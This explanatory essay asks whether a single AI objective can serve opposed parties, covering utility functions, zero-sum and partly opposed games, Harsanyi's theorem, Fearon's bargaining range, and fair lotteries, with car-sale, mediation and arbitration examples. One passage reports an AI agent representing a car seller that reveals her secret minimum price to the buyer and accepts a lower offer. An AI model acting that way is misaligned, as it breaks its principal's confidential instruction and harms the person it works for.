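# Can one AI objective serve opposed parties in games and conflicts?

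## What it means for one objective to serve two sides

An AI system usually acts for one person or organization at a time, but some systems act for several people, companies or states at once, and these may want different or even opposite things. An AI's objective is the measure its designers build it to maximize. The question of whether a single objective can serve all these parties draws on game theory (the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide), bargaining theory, and social choice theory (the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision).

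Suppose a seller advertises a used car at $15,000 but would accept as little as $12,000, and a buyer would pay up to $14,000. Both ask the same AI to get them the best price, which means the highest price for the seller and the lowest for the buyer. Every $100 the AI gains for one costs the other $100, yet both would rather trade at $13,000 than have no deal. The AI can't do what both have asked, but whether it can still serve both depends on what "serve" means.

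### Putting numbers on preferences

A party is a person, group or state with its own preferences over outcomes. A utility function represents those preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the party likes better. One natural utility function for the seller is the sale price minus $12,000, or 0 if there is no sale. A sale at $13,000 has a utility of 1,000 for the seller, and a sale at $14,000 has a utility of 2,000. A natural utility function for the buyer is $14,000 minus the price, or 0 if there is no sale.

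If outcomes were always certain, any numbers in the right order would do. But an AI mostly has to act without knowing how things will turn out, so the numbers must also rank lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 50% chance of selling at $14,000 and a 50% chance of not selling. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

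expected utility = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

For the seller, that lottery comes to 0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 1,000. A certain sale at $13,200 has a utility of 1,200, so this seller takes the certain sale. (These numbers describe someone who doesn't mind risk as such. A seller who dreads being stuck with the car would need different ones.)

The zero point and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. If someone doubles all the seller's numbers and adds 500, the certain sale has an expected utility of 2,900 and the lottery 2,500, so the seller still prefers the sale. In general, replacing u with a × u + b, for any positive a and any b, changes every expected utility in the same way, so it never reverses a preference between lotteries. Other changes can. Squaring the seller's original numbers keeps the certain outcomes in order, but the certain sale then has an expected utility of 1,440,000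 and the lottery 2,000,000, so the numbers now describe a seller who prefers the lottery.

This freedom to rescale utilities becomes a problem when a second party is involved. At $13,000 the seller and the buyer both have a utility of 1,000, but they don't necessarily gain equally, because multiplying all the buyer's utilities by ten would leave the buyer's preferences unchanged. Dollars don't solve the problem, since $1,000 may be a month's rent to one of them and a trivial amount to the other. Adding the two utilities requires choosing an exchange rate, which the parties' choices between lotteries don't supply.

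### Principals and policies

A principal is a party on whose behalf an AI acts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals from people whose interests the model should merely take into account, such as third parties in a conversation. The car example is hard because the buyer and the seller are both principals. If only the seller had engaged the AI, the buyer would be a party to the sale but not a principal.

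The same structure appears at much larger scales. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes two or more principals, perhaps individuals, companies or states, considering whether to build or buy an agent together to act for them. The agent could be a robot, a corporation or a web-based AI system. A companion paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), gives two examples. In one, two nations, allies or adversaries, are deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. In the other, a couple's household robot receives conflicting commands from its two owners.

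Such principals need to agree on a policy, a full plan for what the AI does after each thing it may observe. A small policy for the car sale would be to propose $13,500 if the inspection finds no faults and $12,500 if it finds rust. In Critch and Russell's formal version, a policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the whole history of observations and actions. The AI may also choose randomly between two policies at the start and then follow the chosen one throughout. A principal's expected utility from that mixture is the average of its expected utilities from the two policies, weighted by the chance of choosing each.

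Each principal judges a policy by its expected utility, based on that principal's own utility function and beliefs about the world. Critch and Russell found that when the principals' beliefs differ, a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights is no longer an adequate guide for the AI as observations come in.

### Zero-sum games and Pareto-optimality

In a zero-sum game, the parties' utilities add up to zero in every outcome. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 for each player. Since the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, the essential condition is that the parties have opposite preferences, including over lotteries between outcomes. Textbooks call such games "strictly competitive", and a theorem shows that rescaling the utilities can make them zero-sum.

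That definition has to include lotteries because two parties can rank the certain outcomes in opposite orders and still agree when a lottery is one of the options. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob must share a cake. Each assigns 0 to getting none, 20 to getting half and 30 to getting all of it, so they rank the three certain outcomes in opposite orders. But tossing a coin for the whole cake gives each of them an expected utility of 15, and splitting it gives each of them 20. Both prefer the split to the coin toss, so they are only partly opposed, and an AI can serve them both by choosing the split over the coin toss.

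The car sale mixes opposed and shared interests. At every price between $12,000 and $14,000, the two utilities add up to 2,000, so shifting the zero point makes the haggling zero-sum. If there is no sale, they add up to 0. The parties are therefore completely opposed on the price, but they agree that there should be a deal.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. Going home without a deal fails this test, because a sale at $13,000 would leave both parties better off. Every price from $12,000 to $14,000 passes, including $12,050, which gives the buyer almost all of the gain. The test rules out waste but does not measure fairness. Similarly, a policy is Pareto-optimal if any other policy that raises one principal's expected utility lowers another's. In a zero-sum game, every result passes, including one where the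 AI deliberately lets one side win.

### Three meanings of "serve both"

In the strictest sense, an objective serves both sides if it ranks outcomes and lotteries exactly as each party does. One utility function would then represent both the seller's and the buyer's preferences, and either of them could delegate any decision to the AI and get the choice they would have made themselves.

On a weaker reading, the AI only has to pick outcomes that each party has reason to accept over the fallback, meaning what each gets without an agreement. An objective that ranks a price of $13,000 highest matches neither the seller's ranking nor the buyer's, but both do better at that price than with no sale. Critch frames the joint purchase of an AI in this way. If the parties can't agree on a policy, they may buy separate machines that compete with each other, which could lead to disputes between household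 robots or an arms race between nations. He argues that unless the shared system looks better than that to everyone involved, it will never exist, so the question of whose values it ought to serve is moot.

Parties can sometimes agree on a new fallback during a negotiation. The Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a dispute between a landlord and a tenant that had reached an impasse. The mediator, Sankary, asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it recommended $275,000. Without revealing the number, he asked both sides to agree to accept it if their talks failed. They agreed, which in effect made ChatGPT's figure their new fallback, then resumed talking and negotiated a settlement of $270,000 themselves.

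People can also mean that one rule, "help whoever you act for", applies to each side separately. The seller's AI and the buyer's AI run on the same instructions, much as opposing lawyers owe the same duty of loyalty to different clients. The resulting utility functions differ, with the seller's AI ranking a price of $14,000 above $12,000 and the buyer's AI doing the reverse.

This rule is easy to confuse with "help whoever you are talking to", which works well enough when the AI talks only to its principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an AI that fails its principal by helping the other party. The AI represents the seller of a used car, who is asking $15,000 and has told it to keep her $12,000 minimum secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, the AI, trying to be helpful, answers "$12,000". The buyer then offers $11,500, take it or leave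 it, and the AI says that works and adds that the seller seems motivated.

The answer differs between these readings. A single utility function can rank outcomes as both parties do only if they already agree on the ranking. An objective that both have reason to accept is possible when some outcome is better for both than the fallback, as a range of prices is in the car sale. Wholly opposed parties have no such outcome. Developers can always give both sides' AIs the same rule, but the two AIs then work against each other, and the rule alone doesn't determine which side does better.

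### Why the question is practical

AI systems already do this kind of work. Li and Shi's examples include Google's "Ask for Me", which phones small businesses about prices on a searcher's behalf, and an agent from Pine AI, Li's employer, which disputes bills over the phone. In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each had a separate Claude agent, and the agents closed 186 deals over the employees' belongings.

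In mediation, a single system deals with both sides. Adri, an AI mediator from the company Dyspute.ai, first interviews each party privately, according to Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*. It then makes a non-binding proposal, which the parties vote to accept or reject. Adri can succeed only by proposing something both will accept. The company's founder told LawSites (2026) that it suits two-party disputes involving less than $25,000.

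It is harder for one objective to serve both sides in arbitration, because an award can leave one side with much less than it hoped for. The American Arbitration Association and its international division offer an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued only on documents. A human arbitrator reviews each outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Participation is voluntary, so both parties accept the procedure before either knows who will win.

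Office tools have moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced a version of Claude for the workplace chat program Slack, where one Claude joins a channel and takes requests from everyone in it. Cat Wu, who heads product for Anthropic's earlier agents, described those agents to Fortune (2026) as "very single-player". OpenAI is retiring group chats in ChatGPT but still wants the product to become more collaborative.

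Most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, has assumed a single user or a group in close agreement. This focus was reasonable, since Critch and Russell call the single-principal problem very difficult and warn against neglecting it. But the assumption is now built into chat formats and training methods. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard chat format has one slot for "the user". The interfaces tested had no others for additional people, so the researchers put everyone's messages in that slot and labelled each with its speaker. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers, also typically reduces those ratings to one score.

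Yang and colleagues write the problem with several users as maximizing a weighted sum,

w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂ + … + w_N × U_N,

where each U is one user's utility and each w is that user's priority, subject to rules about authority and about who may see what. Their tests fix the priorities in advance. When a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model and an engineer asks to carry on, the AI should follow the chief executive. They leave to future work the general problem of combining preferences when the weights vary between users or tasks. A company can often fall back on rank to set the weights, but a buyer and a seller have no common boss.

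## Measuring how far the parties are opposed

Before choosing an objective for an AI that acts for several parties, its designers need to know how much those parties disagree. For two parties, they can plot each possible outcome, including the fallback, as a point on a chart, with one party's utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. A point above and to the right of another is better for both parties.

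Lotteries fill in the space between the points. A fair coin toss between two outcomes lies halfway along the straight line joining them. If all the outcomes lie on one falling line, so do all the lotteries, and any move along the line helps one party and hurts the other. Such parties are wholly opposed. If the outcomes don't all lie on one line, some three of them form a triangle, and from a point inside a triangle there is always room to move a little up and to the right. Both parties then prefer some lottery to another, so they are at most partly opposed. (If the line rises, the two parties have the same preferences.)

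Designers can get each party's utilities by asking it about lotteries. Suppose a chess player scores a loss as 0 and a win as 1. If she is indifferent between a draw and a lottery with a 70% chance of a win and a 30% chance of a loss, a draw has a utility of 0.7 for her.

In chess, how far the players are opposed depends on how each values a draw, even though the rules stay the same. With White's value listed first, a win for White lies at (1, 0) and a win for Black at (0, 1). If both players value a draw at 0.5, it lies on the line between those points and they are wholly opposed. If both value it at 0.7, it lies above the line, and both prefer it to tossing a fair coin for the win, which would give each of them 0.5. If both value it at 0.3, both would rather toss the coin. If White values it at 0.7 and Black at 0.3, the draw is back on the line and the players are again wholly opposed.

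### Why opposed rankings are not enough

In each of those cases, White ranks the results win, draw, loss, and Black ranks them in the opposite order. A designer who asked only for rankings would always conclude that the players were wholly opposed.

Some textbooks take the same shortcut. *Strictly Competitive Games*, a chapter from a game theory course, defines opposition only by how the players rank outcomes that are certain, not lotteries over them. Its example has six outcomes, with utilities of (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 2), (6, 0), (2, 5) and (1, 6). The players rank these in exactly opposite order, but they can still agree about lotteries, because (6, 0) adds up to 6 while the other pairs add up to 7. For example, both would prefer (5, 2) to a lottery with a 75% chance of (6, 0) and a 25% chance of (1, 6), which has an expected utility of 4.75 for the first player and 1.5 for the second.

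Once lotteries count, opposition has a much tighter meaning. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, proved the theorem that lets wholly opposed games be treated as zero-sum. If u₁ and u₂ are the two players' utility functions, then in every outcome

u₂ = −a × u₁ + b

for some positive number a and some number b. This is the falling line on the chart. The game theorist Robert Aumann had stated the result in a 1987 survey without proving it, and Adler and colleagues could find no proof elsewhere.

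The triangle argument above doesn't settle the matter for games, because each player controls only their own actions. The players can randomize separately, but that can't produce every lottery over outcomes, and it might not produce the one that would benefit both. To avoid this problem, one of the paper's two proofs rescales player 1's utility and player 2's loss to run from 0 to 1. Player 1's best outcome must be player 2's worst, so both numbers are 1 there. Likewise, both are 0 at player 1's worst outcome.

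Suppose the two numbers differ somewhere, and let X be the outcome where the gap between them is largest. The players can give player 1 the same expected utility as X by randomizing between the actions that lead to player 1's best and worst outcomes. Because the game is wholly opposed, player 2 must also be indifferent between X and this randomization, so the average gap under the randomization equals the gap at X. But the average includes player 1's best outcome, where the gap is zero, and no other gap is larger than the one at X, so the average must be smaller. This is a contradiction, so the two numbers are the same everywhere.

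Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extended the theorem to a much wider class of games, including some where players choose from a continuous range of actions. They also caution that when players have opposed rankings, those rankings usually stop being opposed once the players can randomize.

### Money and power are not utilities

Payoffs in game theory are utilities, so two parties dividing a fixed amount of money, land or parliamentary seats can both prefer one way of dividing it to another. Alice and Bob's cake was a fixed amount, yet both preferred splitting it to tossing a coin for it. In *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, Abram Demski objects to the common practice of calling a dispute zero-sum because the amount of the resource is fixed.

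The more a fixed sum of money matters to the parties dividing it, the further they are from total opposition. Suppose utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption that makes each extra dollar worth less than the last. Someone who has $100 would accept as little as $41.42 in place of a fair coin toss for another $100. Someone who has $10,000 would need at least $49.88, which is close to the toss's average payout of $50. So two large companies arguing over a small invoice are almost completely opposed about the money, while two people arguing over most of their savings have a strong shared interest in avoiding an all-or-nothing result.

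A constant total isn't a reliable sign of opposition in utilities either. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each say "heads" or "tails". Alice gets 1 if they match and Bob gets 1 if they don't, so the total is always 1. Demski multiplies Alice's numbers by 100. The total is now 100 when they match and 1 when they don't, but the players are as opposed as before and their payoffs still lie on a falling line.

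In a wholly opposed game, it makes sense to assume that the other side will do whatever hurts you most, and to pick the plan whose worst case is least bad. An AI that mistook a dispute over savings for such a game could reason the same way and turn down a settlement that both parties wanted.

### Splitting a game into shared and opposed parts

In most disputes the parties are partly opposed, and their utilities can be split into a shared part and an opposed part. The shared part is the average of the two parties' utilities in each outcome. The opposed part is half the difference between their utilities, positive for one party and negative for the other. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, describe this as the unique way to write a game as a common-interest game plus a zero-sum game, and credit the result to a 2010 paper by Kalai and Kalai.

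In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| What the players do | Utilities | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, +2.5 |
| Only the second cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | +2.5, −2.5 |
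| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The shared part is highest when both players cooperate, so a shared AI that maximized it would have them both cooperate. The table also shows why players acting separately tend to defect. Switching from cooperation to defection always adds 2.5 to a player's opposed part, but lowers the shared part by only 0.5 if the other player cooperates, or by 1.5 if the other player defects. Each player therefore gains by defecting whatever the other does, even though each gets 1 when both defect and 3 when both cooperate.

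This split requires a common unit of utility, which is a serious weakness. Multiplying the second player's utilities by ten changes no preferences, but it raises the shared part to 16.5 when both cooperate and to 25 when only the first player does. An AI maximizing the shared part would now have the first player cooperate and the second defect, giving the first player the worst possible result. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) notes the same problem with a related split, which separates out a potential game, where a single function tracks what each player gains by changing their own action. Rescaling the utilities or adding a duplicate action changes that split too.

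### Reducing opposition to a single score

Correlation avoids the problem of units because rescaling either party's utilities doesn't change it. It is −1 when the points lie exactly on a falling line and +1 when they lie on a rising one. For the prisoner's dilemma, it is about −0.69 if the four outcomes are counted equally. By this measure the players are strongly opposed, although both would gain a great deal from cooperating.

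Researchers have used several types of correlation to measure opposition. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses the ordinary correlation between the utilities that AI agents obtain in a given situation. The result depends on how the agents behave as well as on what they want, and a value near zero could mean either indifference or a complicated relationship. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) correlates only the rankings of two debaters' payoffs, and finds some room for cooperation throughout its model. But rankings leave out how each party values lotteries over the outcomes. When both chess players value a draw at 0.7, the rank correlation is −1, as if they were wholly opposed, while the ordinary correlation is −0.90.

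Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, say a good measure should give the top score only for identical preferences, give the bottom score only for opposite ones, and stay the same under any rescaling that leaves preferences unchanged. Their measure standardizes each utility function by subtracting a baseline, such as the average, and dividing by the overall size of what is left. The score is 1 minus half the distance between the two standardized functions. They designed it to compare a principal with the AI acting for it, but the formula works for any two utility functions. With the standardization used in their experiments, the players in the prisoner's dilemma score 0.08 out of 1.

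These measures differ in which outcomes they count. Sourbut and colleagues count every outcome, because which ones actually occur depends on the players' skill as well as their preferences. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* first removes dominated strategies, meaning those that are never better than some alternative. In the prisoner's dilemma this leaves only mutual defection, and a correlation can't be calculated from a single outcome. Removing dominated strategies may be reasonable for two AIs that each serve one party and can't make binding agreements. For a shared AI, it excludes the most important outcome, mutual cooperation, which the AI could choose for both players.

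The way designers list the outcomes can change the correlation. In the car sale, if they list no sale and two prices, $12,500 and $13,500, the correlation between the buyer's and seller's utilities is +0.14. If they list no sale and five prices, from $12,000 to $14,000 in steps of $500, it is −0.50. The parties and the car are the same, but the longer list gives more weight to the haggling and less to the shared interest in a deal. The chart doesn't have this problem, because adding more prices along the same line doesn't change its shape.

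Another measure of opposition is how much the parties must give up because they can't all have their favourite outcome. Sourbut and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway, worth 6 to each car, and a beach road, worth 2, with a penalty for congestion if both take the same route. If each car could have the motorway to itself, the average would be 6. The best average they can achieve is 4, with one car on each road. Comparing these averages again requires a common unit.

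A good score doesn't guarantee a good result. Sourbut and colleagues also constructed games in which the players' preferences are almost perfectly aligned as a group, yet the only stable outcome, where neither player gains by changing course alone, is close to the worst possible. This can happen because the score covers all the outcomes, including those that the players' incentives don't lead to. A score may help designers compare many disputes quickly, but the chart is more informative about any one dispute.

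### Why costly fights leave room for agreement

In a war or a lawsuit, as in the car sale, both sides lose something if they fail to agree. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses this to argue that, under broad conditions, there is a settlement both sides should prefer to fighting.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 10 from the fighting itself. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between 40 and 60 than with war. On the chart, the possible splits form a falling line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), and war is the point (40, 40), well below it. The states are wholly opposed on where to draw the border but agree that they shouldn't fight over it.

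More generally, let p be side A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize. Both prefer a settlement when A's share x satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

This is the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs. If A's chance of winning rises to 70%, the range moves from 40–60 to 60–80 but stays the same width. Greater strength gets A a better deal, but both sides still have a reason to make one. Choosing a point within the range is a separate problem.

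The argument assumes that there is some true probability of each side winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon considers these assumptions fairly weak, which makes it puzzling that wars happen at all. (He sets aside leaders who are irrational, or who leave the costs to their soldiers and citizens.)

His first explanation is that each side has private information and reasons to misrepresent it. If both states are certain of victory, each expects 90 from war, and no split can give them both that much. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about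 this, and revealing Japan's war plan would have made it less likely to work.

War is possible even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 10 or 40, and thinks them equally likely. B would accept a demand for just under 60 in either case. A demand for just under 90 succeeds only if B's cost is 40, and otherwise leads to a war worth 40 to A. The larger demand gives A nearly 65 on average, so A does best by making it, despite the 50% risk of war. B can't prevent this just by announcing that its cost is 10, since it would have the same reason to say so if its cost were 40. In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia's warnings that it would fight had little effect on German leaders.

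The other main explanation is that the sides may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose whoever attacks first has a 65% chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth 55 to either state, and no split gives both 55. Some settlements would still be better for both than war, but at least one side would always have reason to break them. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of workable settlements and make other problems worse. He gives more weight to shifts in power. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to make only modest demands later, so a declining rival may attack now to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept.

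He is less convinced that some prizes are impossible to divide. Two princes can't both be king of Spain, but states can pay each other, trade one issue against another, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without fighting. Domestic politics often stops states from doing the same. Economists explain costly lawsuits much as he explains wars, by what each side privately knows about the strength of its case.

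### Three or more parties

Total opposition can't hold between every pair in a group of three. If Ana and Ben rank everything in opposite orders, and Ben and Carla do too, then Ana and Carla must rank everything in the same order. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that pure conflict is almost entirely confined to two-player games for this sort of reason. Among three players, some pair usually has a chance to cooperate, if only against the other player.

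Dafoe and colleagues think pure conflict is unusual even between two players. If two players have two actions each, and each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some common interest. This count treats every pattern of preferences alike, so it can't show how often the parties to real disputes are wholly opposed, but Dafoe and colleagues believe this is relatively rare too.

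With three or more parties, a constant total no longer means that any two of them are opposed. Suppose three people are dividing 100 points of utility. Moving from (34, 33, 33) to (50, 50, 0) leaves the total unchanged and helps the first two at the third's expense. Demski points out that any two-player game can form part of a three-player zero-sum game. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma has a third party whose utility is minus the sum of the other two's. When both players cooperate the utilities are (3, 3, −6), and when both defect they are (1, 1, −2). The total is always zero, yet the first two players both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They could be two firms agreeing to keep prices high, with their customers as the third party. An AI acting for the two firms could serve both by arranging the agreement. An AI that also acted for the customers couldn't make all three better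 off by changing the outcome, because the total never rises.

Designers therefore need to check each pair of parties as well as the whole group. They also need to ask the parties about outcomes, because the parties' actions can be misleading. Hwang and Rey-Bellet give the example of three firms that each choose how much to produce, with extra output from any firm lowering the price for all. Adding to one firm's profits an amount that depends only on the other firms' output doesn't change that firm's best choice. Suitable additions can turn the same market into a game in which all three firms have identical payoffs, or one in which their payoffs always add up to zero. The firms' best choices are the same in both games, so designers can't tell from production decisions alone whether the firms' interests coincide or conflict.

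## Checking whether one utility function can serve both sides

No utility function can match the rankings of two wholly opposed parties, but designers might settle for one that takes account of both without matching either. The economist John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 showing that such a function must be a weighted sum of the parties' own utility functions. When the parties are wholly opposed, an AI with such a function can only side with one, side with the other, or be indifferent to the outcome.

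### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how a society should rank its options when its members disagree. An AI acting for several parties faces the same problem. Harsanyi assumed that each party ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the society (here, the AI) does so too, and that the AI is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the parties are. It follows that the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities plus a constant, a result that Mongin (1994) counts among the most fascinating in early social choice theory. For two parties, A and B,

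u = w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B + c.

These assumptions alone allow zero or negative weights. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) explains that the weights can all be positive if the AI also prefers any lottery that is better for one party and no worse for the others. The theorem fails unless everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Ranking lotteries by expected utility amounts to satisfying four axioms, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out:

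- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if X is better than Y, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of Z.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

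Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also give a proof that needs little mathematics. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. They compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either toss gives Ann a 50% chance of an apple and Bob a 50% chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the AI must be too.

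If two coconuts count as 0, this means the value of pleasing both must equal the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. When Bob always gets a coconut, the AI has to rank Ann's possible fruits, and lotteries over them, as Ann does. The value of pleasing Ann alone is therefore her utility times a fixed weight. The same is true for Bob, and adding the two values gives the weighted sum of their utilities.

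### Why the weighted sum takes a side

Ann and Bob can both have the fruit they like. Wholly opposed parties can't both gain, and their utilities always satisfy u_B = −a × u_A + b for some positive a. Putting this into the weighted sum gives

w_A × u_A + w_B × (−a × u_A + b) = (w_A − a × w_B) × u_A + constant.

Only A's utility is left, multiplied by a single number. If that number is positive, the AI ranks every lottery as A does; if it is negative, as B does; and if it is zero, the AI is indifferent among all lotteries.

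In the car sale, once the buyer and the seller have agreed to trade, their utilities always add up to 2,000, so a is 1. With a weight of 0.51 on the seller and 0.49 on the buyer, the objective is

0.02 × (price − 12,000) + 980.

An AI maximizing this utility function sets the price at $14,000, just as it would if the seller had all the weight. A tiny lead in weight is enough, because multiplying a utility function by 0.02 doesn't change which outcome scores highest. With equal weights, every price scores 1,000. Multiplying all the buyer's utilities by ten doesn't change the buyer's preferences, but with equal weights the AI then sets the price at $12,000, and the buyer gets all the gain from the sale.

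Giving both parties' utilities positive weight doesn't show that an AI serves both sides. In most disputes, positive weights at least stop the AI from choosing an option that is worse for everyone than another available one. But when the parties' utilities always add up to zero, no option is worse for everyone, so the weights rule nothing out, as Epstein and Segal note.

A cleverer formula wouldn't help while Harsanyi's assumptions hold. If two chess players both value a draw at 0.5, they are indifferent between a draw and a fair coin toss for the win, so the AI must be indifferent too. Its utility for a draw is then halfway between its utilities for the two possible wins. The same reasoning determines where every other outcome falls between the two wins when the sides are wholly opposed. The assumptions leave open only which side's win the AI prefers, if either.

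### What indifference leaves room for

An AI that is indifferent to who wins a contest can still serve interests the parties share outside it, because parties with such interests are only partly opposed. Suppose a lawsuit moves x dollars from B to A and costs each side c dollars in fees. If we treat dollars as utilities, A gets x − c and B gets −x − c. With a weight of 1 on each, the sum is −2c, so the AI doesn't care who wins but wants the case settled cheaply. Similarly, two racing teams might both want their drivers to be safe, and two chess players might both want a match without cheating.

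With unequal weights, the AI again has a reason to spend money on the contest. If A's weight is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, the objective becomes 0.2x − c, where x is the amount moved from B to A and c is what each side spends. The AI would then spend up to $20 of each side's money to move $100 from B to A.

An AI that weights the buyer and seller equally and is indifferent to the price can still give one side more of the gain. It has to choose some price for the car, and a trivial difference can decide which. If closing at $14,000 saved a dollar in paperwork compared with every other price, the AI would choose it and give the seller the entire $2,000 gain. Designers who want a price near the middle have to give the AI a reason to choose one.

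Harsanyi's assumptions also exclude anything that none of the parties cares about. Epstein and Segal point out that if the AI must be indifferent whenever all the parties are, only the parties' rankings can affect its choices. Suppose two companies can settle a lawsuit by agreeing to hide a dangerous defect from the public. An AI that considers only the companies' utilities would not count the harm to the public. Designers who want it to protect outsiders can include the public as another party, or restrict the AI's actions regardless of its objective.

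### Can a fair lottery serve both?

A weighted sum of utilities gives an AI no reason to toss a coin between two people with equal claims. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections* illustrates this with one kidney and two people who need it. Each assigns a utility of 1 to getting the kidney and 0 to not getting it.

| Policy | First person | Second person | Sum | Worse-off person |
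|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to the second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The sum is 1 in every case, so an AI that maximizes it has no reason to prefer a coin toss to giving the kidney to the first person. Many people would say that the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem on these grounds in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967).

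Designers can make an AI choose the toss by having it maximize the expected utility of whoever is worse off, as in the last column. But no utility function over the two outcomes can rank the toss first. The toss's expected utility is an average of the two outcomes' utilities, so the toss ties with both outcomes if their utilities are equal and loses to the better one if they aren't. The worse-off rule therefore violates the independence axiom. According to *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, so do much weaker requirements that people's chances be fair.

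The rule also depends on how designers scale the utilities. If they triple the second person's numbers, the best lottery gives the first person a 75% chance of the kidney, since 0.75 × 1 equals 0.25 × 3.

Epstein and Segal propose dropping independence for the society while keeping it for each individual. In its place they require a strict preference for a fair coin toss between two options that are equally good overall but favour different people. They also require symmetry: if two options are equally good, a lottery giving one-third to the first and two-thirds to the second must be as good as the reverse. Together with conditions like Harsanyi's, these imply an objective that is a quadratic function of the parties' expected utilities. One example is

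U_A + U_B + U_A × U_B,

which comes to 1 if either person gets the kidney for certain and 1.25 for the coin toss.

In *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, Harsanyi (1975) rejected Diamond's objection. Epstein and Segal report his argument that giving artificial lotteries a moral role would lead to highly counterintuitive policies. They call his arguments cogent, though they themselves defend using lotteries. Another point in Harsanyi's favour is that one person gets the kidney and the other doesn't, with or without a coin toss.

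An AI that prefers tossing coins may also be unable to act on the result, a problem that an AI following Harsanyi does not have. Suppose the coin favours the first person. If the AI applies the worse-off rule again, giving that person the kidney scores 0 and tossing again scores 0.5, so it keeps tossing forever. Designers can have it commit to a full policy before the first toss, but it must then carry out a decision that its own rule would no longer recommend.

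Defenders of Harsanyi can account for fairness by including the procedure in the description of the outcome. Suppose that for each person winning is worth 1, losing a fair toss is worth 0.1, and being passed over without a toss is worth 0. The AI then prefers the toss, because its expected sum is 1.1, compared with 1 for choosing a winner without it. This works only if the people themselves care about the procedure, in which case they also share an interest in using a fair one.

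The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies Harsanyi's side of the argument to AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post warns that intuitions about how to distribute good things may be a poor guide to distributing utility, and recommends against adding a term for equality to the AI's utility function. This warning applies more strongly to an AI that makes many decisions over a long period than to one that settles a single dispute. If two parties bind themselves beforehand to the result of one coin toss, they avoid the problem of endless tosses, and Diamond's case for the lottery seems strong.

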